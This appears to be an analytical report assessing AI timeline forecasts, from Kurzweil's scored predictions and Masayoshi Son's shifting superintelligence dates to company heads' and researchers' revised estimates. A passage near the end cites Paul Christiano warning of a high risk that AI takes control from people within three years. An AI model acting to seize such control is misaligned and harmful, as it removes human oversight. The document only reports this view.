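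The usual objection to the Turing test is that imitating people is not the same as being intelligent. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) traces this objection through critics from Ned Block in 1981 onwards, who held that passing depends on copying human culture and style and may be little evidence of general ability. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models now routinely pass the test in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

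Jones and Bergen's own results support the objection. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its success rate without changing its intelligence. Without a character, GPT-4o did no better than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, although GPT-4o is obviously more capable. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human.

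Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. They are right that passing takes some real ability, since a character prompt would not have enabled ELIZA to pass a fifteen-minute test. But that ability could still be well below the human level in areas that nobody asked about in such a short test.

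A pass under the bet's rules would be much stronger evidence, but not for everything Kurzweil now predicts. A text conversation cannot show whether a machine can manage a month-long project or fix a boiler. The human foils need not be experts, so the machine could pass by matching three ordinary people, whereas Kurzweil's current definition of AGI requires expertise in every field. He could therefore win the bet even if he is wrong about AGI in 2029. He could also lose it despite being right, if the machine showed more knowledge than a person would have.

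Some researchers would rather stop measuring AI by its resemblance to people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and others, who would instead assess whether a system suits a particular role, whether it helps or weakens the people who work with it, and how it affects society. These assessments are more useful before deploying a system, but they can't settle a bet about human-level intelligence.

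### How his earlier predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. In March 2026 RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* ("Genius scientist predicted the exact date of humanity's end") gave 86% as the accuracy of his forecasts in general.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the volunteers' verdicts were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included these predictions as one of five case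 studies in judging AI forecasts.

Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously, but that may not fully explain why his marks differed from those of Armstrong's volunteers. One contributor to the discussion of Armstrong's results noted that if Kurzweil expressed himself unclearly, volunteers would sometimes mark a prediction he hadn't meant to make, and most such accidental predictions would be false. Vague wording also makes the result depend on how generous the marker is. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, gave Kurzweil only 10–20%. Armstrong, who was willing to call a prediction "weakly true" if most of it held up, gave him 50% or more.

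For 2019, Armstrong split the book's predictions into 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to rate each of them on a five-point scale from true to false, and supplied them in random order. Thirty-four people returned ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals:

| Verdict | Share |
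|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Even if "weakly true" counts as correct, his success rate is 24%, much worse than for 2009. The markers were volunteers, so they may not be typical, but they would have had to be very harsh to give a good record such a low score.

They disagreed most about a statement that computing would be so widespread that it would rarely matter if a student had no computer. The answer depends on what "rarely" means and which students are considered. They also disagreed about whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks and other electromechanical parts. Armstrong thought this claim was simply false. Other statements were hard to mark at all. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* wondered what Kurzweil meant by saying that employees' own learning would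 be a growing component of most employment, and that this would complicate some unspecified issue.

Five statements received only "false" ratings from the volunteers. All five concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could make a caller seem physically present. They are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Counting them separately makes his record look worse, just as splitting one successful forecast into five statements would have made it look better.

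### From gadgets to general intelligence

Many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 depended on people wanting a technology as well as on engineers building it. He expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote. That was false in 2019 and became true in 2020 because of the pandemic, although the technology had existed for years. His forecast of human-level AI depends much less on what customers choose, so failures of this kind are weak evidence about whether it will come true.

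His successes aren't very good evidence for his AI forecast either. The volunteers gave their best score to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Their second best went to a more impressive prediction, that people would use almost unbreakable encryption and still worry about databases recording their every move. Kurzweil could make that prediction by seeing where existing technology was heading, but to date human-level AI he had to guess when researchers would solve a problem that nobody in 1999 knew how to solve. One person who had marked the earlier predictions thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and was much better on software. That would be encouraging for his 2029 forecast, but it was only one marker's impression.

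Kurzweil's confidence does seem relevant. He stated these predictions without probabilities, and more than half of those made twenty years ahead were false. A reader in 1999 who knew this would happen should have been much less confident in his thirty-year prediction of human-level AI than Kurzweil, who was nearly certain. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse, which may be true, but nobody has scored a comparable set from anyone else. By 2026 the record matters less, because the performance of actual AI systems is much better evidence about 2029 than the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality.

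Kurzweil may have been mostly early. Armstrong proposed scoring the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case they were ten years too soon, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected. Their score should rise even if he wasn't early, because many of the predictions will stay true once they become true.

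## The 2035 claims of Masayoshi Son and others

Masayoshi Son's best-known prediction is for a later date than Kurzweil's but a much more extreme event. In Riyadh in October 2024, he said that artificial superintelligence would exist by 2035, defining it as AI 10,000 times smarter than a human brain. Before then he had given later dates, and in June 2026 he gave a much nearer one.

### From 2047 to 2035, and then to 2028

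In February 2017, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Son predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years, or by about 2047. He also expected a single chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 by then, according to The Japan Times (2017). Futurism notes that he had made the same prediction in 2016.

In October 2023 Son split his forecast into two events. AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all people put together. Superintelligence, at 10,000 times human intelligence, would take 20 years. Reuters (2023) described the ten-year forecast as his first timeline for AGI, although he had been giving one for years under the name "singularity". Son said he thought he was the only person who expected AGI within a decade, but Kurzweil had been predicting since 1999 that AI would reach human level in 2029.

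Son gave the 2035 date eight months later, at SoftBank's annual meeting on 21 June 2024, where he said that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024). *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) reports that he put AGI three to five years away. That October he shortened this estimate to two or three years, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years* (2024), and at the end of the month he repeated the 2035 date in Riyadh.

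| When he spoke | AGI, or machines above human level | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | about 2047 | about 2047, a chip with an IQ of 10,000 |
| October 2023 | by 2033, ten times all humanity | about 2043, 10,000 times human intelligence |
| June 2024 | 2027–2029, a genius or perhaps ten times an average person | 2035, 10,000 times smarter than humans |
| October 2024 | 2026–2027, equal to a human brain | by 2035, 10,000 times a human brain |
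| June 2026 | no new date | by 2028, "exponentially smarter than all of us" |

Son moved his forecast date for superintelligence 12 years earlier in a little over seven years, eight of them between October 2023 and June 2024. His date for machines that exceed a person's intelligence moved by about 20 years.

Some of the second shift came from an easier target for AGI. In 2023, Son defined AGI as ten times more intelligent than all of humanity, but a year later he defined it as equal to one human brain. Taken literally, the AGI of 2023 would have been millions of times more intelligent than the superintelligence he described in Riyadh, because ten times eight billion people is far more than 10,000. His target for superintelligence rose a hundredfold by his own arithmetic, from an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average score of 100, to 10,000 times human intelligence.

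Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* confused the two events and concluded that Son had quietly pushed his AGI forecast back to 2035, although he had brought it forward that same month.

By June 2026 Son no longer stood by 2035. He told CNBC that superintelligence would come in the next two years, and that in 2024 he had privately expected it in four years, not the ten he gave publicly (Quartz, 2026). Both versions point to 2028. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* reports that he had been trying to be conservative because such predictions shock people. If that is true, 2035 was never his real forecast. But nobody can check a private estimate that he disclosed two years later, and his account makes him look more consistent than his public statements do.

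In his message to shareholders later that month, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) gives no year or multiple and speaks only of bringing superintelligence to life in his seventies. He turns 70 in 2027, so both 2028 and 2035 would fit.

### What the date rests on

In 2017, Son based his argument on hardware. He expected the number of transistors in a processor to pass the number of neurons in a human brain, which he put at 30 billion, by 2018. Total Telecom (2017) reports that he expected 30 times more after 30 years. That is one doubling about every six years, much slower than chips had been improving, so the reported figure may be a mistake.

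Comparing transistors with neurons is cruder than Kurzweil's approach, because a transistor is only a switch, while Kurzweil at least tried to estimate how much computing a neuron's connections do. If counting transistors were enough, a chip should have matched a person in about 2018.

By October 2024 Son had changed his comparison. He said that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and always will, while the number of parameters in AI models (the adjustable values that a network learns) was growing rapidly. He treated synapses and parameters as equivalent. This is a better comparison, but it gives at most a date for matching the brain. Son's argument for going from there to superintelligence, in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), relies on a network of AGI models that stimulate one another and so evolve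 faster. He doesn't estimate how much faster, so neither the ten years nor the factor of 10,000 follows from the argument.

His reason for the 2028 date is stronger. Son said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's engineers had told him that one AI model was designing a future one. He expects each model to build a better successor until human engineers can't keep up. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, whose early versions had helped diagnose problems in their own training. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, but said that AI could not yet design its own successor without people. So AI is speeding up AI research, which is a reason to expect earlier dates, but how far the process will go in two years is still a guess.

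### What could "10,000 times smarter" measure?

Son has never given a unit for his figure of 10,000. It first appeared as an IQ score, but a score that high has no meaning. IQ ranks a person against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The highest score among eight billion people would be expected to be about 195. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare the machine with. IQ scores also can't be used as multiples, since someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

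In Seoul in December 2025, Son explained his figure of 10,000 by telling South Korea's president that the human brain is 10,000 times the goldfish's, and that people will be the fish when superintelligence arrives (RTÉ). He may have been counting neurons. According to a Japanese school newsletter from Kita City, his 2023 keynote also began with a goldfish, and he said in it that intelligence depends on the number of neurons and on learning.

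Somebody could at least count the parts of an AI system. If a parameter equals a synapse, 10,000 brains' worth is

$$10^{4} \times 10^{14} = 10^{18}$$

parameters, a million times as many as in a model with a trillion. But size is a poor guide to ability. A trillion-parameter model has 1% of a brain on this measure, and language models were beating most people in written exams long before any was known to have 100 trillion parameters. A company could also build the enormous network and find that it was not much cleverer than a smaller one.

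Output is easier to measure. A machine that worked 10,000 times as fast as a person would finish a 2,000-hour working year in 12 minutes. But if the work divides neatly, 10,000 copies of a human-level AI could do as much in the same time, and few people would call them a superintelligence. Son's most checkable claim is that superintelligence could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their present level, but even that depends on how quickly people replace their cars.

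It is also unclear whose intelligence AI is supposed to surpass. In Riyadh, the comparison was with one human brain. In SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024), Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's telecoms company, spoke of 10,000 times "the intelligence of humankind" and said IQ tests would no longer be able to measure it. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, took the comparison to be with the most intelligent person alive.

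Son's prediction is wrong under any reading if no AI is clearly better than people by the end of 2035. If one is, the prediction can't be scored as he stated it, because nobody will be able to say whether the AI is 10,000 times smarter or only 50. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would make a fairer test because it includes no multiple, and "superintelligence by 2035" would still be a bold claim.

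In the June 2026 interview, Son also made a much more modest forecast. He expected AI to surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields within the next few years, and to be ten times better than an ordinary person in many of them. Such an AI would not meet Bostrom's definition, which covers practically every field.

### Nine trillion dollars, or 900 trillion?

Son told the Riyadh audience how much money superintelligence would need, but reports of the figure differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The figure is $900 trillion in Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024), $90 trillion in Zhitong's *SoftBank's Son Masayoshi* (2024) and $9 trillion in Techzine. Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son* (2024) gives $900 billion in the headline and $9 trillion in the transcript below.

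The right figure is almost certainly $9 trillion. Son said the money would pay for 200 million chips and data centres drawing 400 gigawatts. Nine trillion dollars comes to $45,000 per chip, including the buildings and power supply, and Vulcan Post puts the price of Nvidia's AI chips at the time at $30,000 to $40,000. The figure would be $4.5 million per chip at $900 trillion, and $4,500 at $900 billion.

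His justification also works only if the investment is $9 trillion. His pessimistic case was that AI would account for 5% of the world economy in ten years. He put that at about $9 trillion a year, so one year's output would repay the whole investment. SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, his June 2025 message to shareholders, repeats the 5% figure and puts it at ¥1,300 trillion, which is $9 trillion at the exchange rate used there.

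Some reports say instead that he asked for "hundreds of billions" of dollars. In the transcript, that is roughly the amount he was saving for SoftBank's own part and the amount he thought a single backer would need.

The repayment argument is weaker than the arithmetic. It treats output as profit, but at the 50% margin Son expects, repayment would take two years. More importantly, the argument explains why superintelligence would be worth paying for if it came, but gives no evidence that it will come by 2035. The forecast also depends on the spending taking place. SoftBank's plans for large data centres in Ohio and France, announced in 2026, total 15 gigawatts, less than 4% of what Son said was necessary.

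In July 2026 Son raised the figure to $5 trillion a year by 2040, without explaining how he had arrived at it (Nairametrics' *AI will require $5 trillion in annual investment by 2040* (2026)). He called this a rounding error if AI revenue reaches 20% of world output. His Riyadh figures imply world output of $180 trillion in the mid-2030s, so AI revenue would be $36 trillion, and $5 trillion would be about 14% of that. World output should be larger by 2040, but $5 trillion would still be a substantial cost.

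### SoftBank's stake, and Son's own reasons

Son has usually had something to sell or fund when making his predictions. In 2017 he told the Barcelona audience that he had bought Arm, the chip designer, because of the coming growth in computing, and he was then raising the $100 billion Vision Fund. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund put $45 billion into that fund, according to Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, so when he spoke in Riyadh he was in the home city of his largest known backer. SoftBank invested $500 million in OpenAI the same month. By July 2026 its completed and planned investments in OpenAI were on course to pass $60 billion by the end of the year, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ balonu" tartışmalarına Masayoshi Son'dan meydan okuma*.

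Son's dates became earlier as these investments grew. This could mean that his investments influence his forecasts, but it would also happen if he became convinced and then invested accordingly. The investments are good evidence that he believes his forecasts, but weaker evidence that he is right, because his record with such bets is so uneven. Arm had returned several times its purchase price by 2024. But the Vision Fund sold its 4.9% stake in Nvidia in 2019, two years after Son had predicted chips with an IQ of 10,000, and missed a gain that Vulcan Post puts at $170 billion.

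Son gives personal reasons for wanting superintelligence, though they have no bearing on when it will arrive. His father died of cancer in 2023 and his mother had a stroke. He thinks a far greater intelligence than ours might cure such diseases, but that AGI would do little about them because it only substitutes for human intelligence, which has not cured them. He hopes superintelligence could also help with earthquakes and pandemics. He sees risks too. In Riyadh he compared the technology to cars, which are useful but need regulation, and in October 2026 he said it could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*).

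### Other people's 2035

Miyakawa said in October 2024 that superintelligence might be possible within ten years. He runs a SoftBank company and used Son's multiple, so he was almost certainly repeating Son's forecast in more tentative terms rather than giving an independent opinion.

The press has also linked 2035 to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, which means between 2030 and 2035. It is fair to say that he expects AGI by 2035, if "by" means "no later than", but wrong to say that he predicts it in 2035, since that is the latest date in his range and not his best guess. He was also talking about AGI, so he was not agreeing with Son about superintelligence.

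Round-ups of AI predictions often list Metaculus forecasts alongside statements like these. A Metaculus date is normally a median, not a deadline or the far end of a range. It also changes as forecasters update, so a figure is hard to trace if it is quoted without the exact question and the date it was recorded.

Suppose a company builds the first AGI in 2034, but by the end of 2035 no AI could be called 10,000 times smarter than a person. Hassabis's range would have been right and a Metaculus median of 2035 would have been very close, but Son's prediction for 2035 would have failed.

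## Dates given by heads of AI companies and by individual researchers

The best-known dates from heads of AI companies are those given by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Most fall between 2025 and 2031, but the four agree less than this suggests because they are not all predicting the same event. Several have also changed their dates.

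| Who | When | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | within five years, so by 2029 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | perhaps by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than all humanity together | 2030 or 2031 |
| Altman | September 2024 | superintelligence | possibly in "a few thousand days" |
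| Altman | September 2025 | models that do things people cannot | by 2030 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | as early as 2026, perhaps much later |
| Amodei | February 2026 | a "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, possibly in 2026 |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | AGI | five to ten years, so 2030 to 2035 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | around 2030, possibly sooner |
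| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

### Musk's date has passed

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he had previously expected full AGI in 2029. *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, a Reuters account of the same interview in the Otago Daily Times, gives a looser version. If AGI means being smarter than the smartest human, Musk said, "it's probably next year, within two years", which means by the end of 2025 or by April 2026.

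His own later forecast implies that he missed the first deadline. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, three weeks after that deadline, he said AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year and would exist no later than 2027. He seems to have missed the looser deadline too. In April 2026 Hassabis was still listing basic things that AI did badly, such as learning from new experiences and keeping track of information through a long task.

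Musk did say "probably". If he meant a 60% chance, a reader who had equally trusted him and someone who said 10% should now favour the other person by 90 to 40, a little over two to one. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI claims, had offered to bet Musk a million dollars that he was wrong, and Musk didn't take the bet.

Musk's other forecast, for AI smarter than all humans, is still open, but he keeps moving the date later. In April 2024 he put it five years away, in 2029. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031, and in July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would exceed the whole of human intelligence in about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). The forecast date had moved about 27 months later in 27 months. AI improved faster in that time than most people expected, so disappointing progress doesn't explain the shift, and Musk seems to repeat "five years" more out of habit than as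 an estimate.

### Altman's two events

In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" and might take longer. Counting from then, 2,000 days ends in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in mid-2038. Since he only called it possible, no outcome could prove him wrong.

A year later, Altman gave a firmer date but described the event less precisely. He told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune's report, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), presented this as a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence. But a pocket calculator also does things that people can't, and a model could do so in many fields while lagging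 behind people in others.

Altman gave a better test in the same interview. He thought that in another couple of years AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. His prediction has held up well so far. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recounts that an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, made with the company's Claude model.

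Nobody can show that people would never have found these proofs, though they had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't do his video editor's job. AI may therefore pass Altman's test years before it reaches AGI.

### Amodei and Hassabis

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies working together like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Amodei's best-known forecast, that AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027.

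In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what had changed in three years. Amodei answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), notes that Amodei put the chance of his "country of geniuses" at 90% within ten years and thought it might even arrive that year. His range extends well past 2027, so a newspaper that quotes the earliest year he mentions is reporting only one end of it.

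In March 2025 Amodei made a shorter-term forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and that people had read too much into it. Mowshowitz still thinks the prediction was clearly wrong. It was wrong as a claim about the software industry, but it described Anthropic well.

Hassabis has shortened his forecast more than any of the others in the past year. By AGI he means a system with all human cognitive abilities, a stricter definition than most companies use. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces his forecasts from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to two or three years that October. The late end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. He attributes the change to progress in AI agents, which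 carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements may not be a neutral report of what he believes.

Other executives define AGI so loosely that a date means little. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he was "70 to 80% there". He was describing how much of AGI already existed, not a probability or a share of the time remaining. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars before it faded away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

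### How a forecast changes in the press

Musk said at Davos that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of 2026. Two months later, Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* (2026) misquoted him as saying "By the end of 2026, AI will surpass human intelligence", which changed his "might" to "will".

In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) used almost the same phrase for Musk's forecast about all of humanity. The two headlines referred to different events, but someone who saw only the headlines would think that Musk had pushed his date back by nearly five years since March.

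Old forecasts can also look new when they are republished. Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's story about Altman on 21 June 2026, under a headline in the present tense, and called the forecast possibly his boldest yet. Only the last line mentions that a version had appeared on 26 September 2025. The June version dates the *Die Welt* interview to late 2025 and adds a comment Musk made that month. But it still places Altman at an event in Texas "this week", even though the event took place in September.

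When Altman said "in another couple of years", he meant about the autumn of 2027, but someone reading the republication in June 2026 would take it to mean the summer of 2028. The republication also makes it look as though Altman was still saying 2030 in mid-2026, when it is evidence only of what he thought nine months earlier.

A Chinese report of Musk's Davos speech has the same problem. *马斯克在达沃斯预测* ("Musk predicts at Davos") (李, 2026), published on the Sina portal on 26 July, dates the speech to "the 22nd" without naming the month, which was January.

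### Hinton, LeCun and Marcus

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, he shortened this to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence". That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so the forecast can't be shown to be too early until 2043.

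Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he spoke of years, if not a decade. A decade from 2024 falls inside the range Hassabis gave in 2025, although the press usually treats LeCun as a sceptic. LeCun disagrees mainly about method. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that researchers need a different design to supply them. He has since left Meta to start a company that is building one, so he has a commercial interest too.

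Marcus mostly disputes other people's dates. He told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that he had been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would fix AI's problems next year. He calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks that larger models being better is only a pattern that has held for a while and has begun to fade.

Marcus was right about Musk's 2025 date. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus may still be right that such systems are unreliable in ways a person wouldn't be, but he underestimated how much they could achieve despite this.

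The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the idea that one date could matter so much. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), he argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will start to improve itself, as those who give the earliest dates expect, and accepts that this could mean his broader view of AI as a normal technology is no longer a good guide.

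The blogger Scott Alexander has published a forecast that is easier to score than any from the company heads. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives an even chance that AI would then take less than ten years to actually do half of those jobs.

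### Which way individual forecasts have moved

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting software company FutureSearch, tracks people who have given at least two precise forecasts of when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its chart covers 13 individuals, including Amodei, Hassabis and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, along with FutureSearch itself and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

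Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, although the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu was among the exceptions. During 2025 several moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will not destroy the world soon") quotes an explanation for the later dates given in 2025. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said people were realising how uneven AI's performance was and how slowly the real world would respond to it. At about that time, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told his followers that progress was somewhat slower than in that scenario. The Independent's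 *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gives his date then as around 2030. By November 2026 he had returned to 2027.

FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time and admits that its definition fits some of the people in the chart only loosely. It also left out most famous people in AI, because they rarely give specific dates or update them. So the chart is a better record of how a small group of careful forecasters changed their minds than of general opinion.

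A forecaster who can tell that next month's news will probably shorten their forecast should shorten it now. Sound forecasters should therefore expect earlier and later revisions to about balance out, taking into account both their likelihood and their size. When everybody moves the same way in the same four months, the simplest explanation is that they all saw the same new models, so their revisions reflect one shared surprise. But dates that moved earlier, then later, then earlier again within three years suggest that forecasters were giving the latest releases too much weight. FutureSearch more or less concedes this, adding that it feels it already knows which way its next revision will go.

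### Why Christiano and Patel shortened their forecasts

In November 2026 several researchers moved their dates much earlier after METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. One was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In 2023 he had given a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would collect most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040.

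Christiano now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down. He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. His reasons were that AI had become able to do research in mathematics and computer science, and that METR's figures suggested AI was already speeding up its own development (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

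Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive by November 2027, so he thinks it probably won't. If companies slow down, as he wants them to, nobody will be able to score the forecast. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned of a high risk that AI would take control from people within three years, but said that he had no quantitative model behind this and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

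Patel changed his mind within about three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field would exist by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. This milestone is the same as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, though he uses a different name for it.

His argument starts from how much AI companies already rely on their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

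Patel then notes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions, but he thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them nothing is of limited use. An AI company only needs a change that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can measure whether the change worked. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his who works in AI believes people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

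Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and then to make as much progress in one year as it made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

### What sceptics answered

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies to objections from readers. Cindy Wu argued that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

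This answer is reasonable for the early stage of training. It is less convincing for the work that AI still does badly, because predicting text well is not the same as running a project well, and nobody has an equally simple score for running a project.

Another reader said he used AI at work all day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but claimed that AI research is one of the exceptions and that progress there will spread to everything else.

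Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* has data on that exception. Forecasters often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give time horizons of many hours. Naam looked at figures OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty instructions and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

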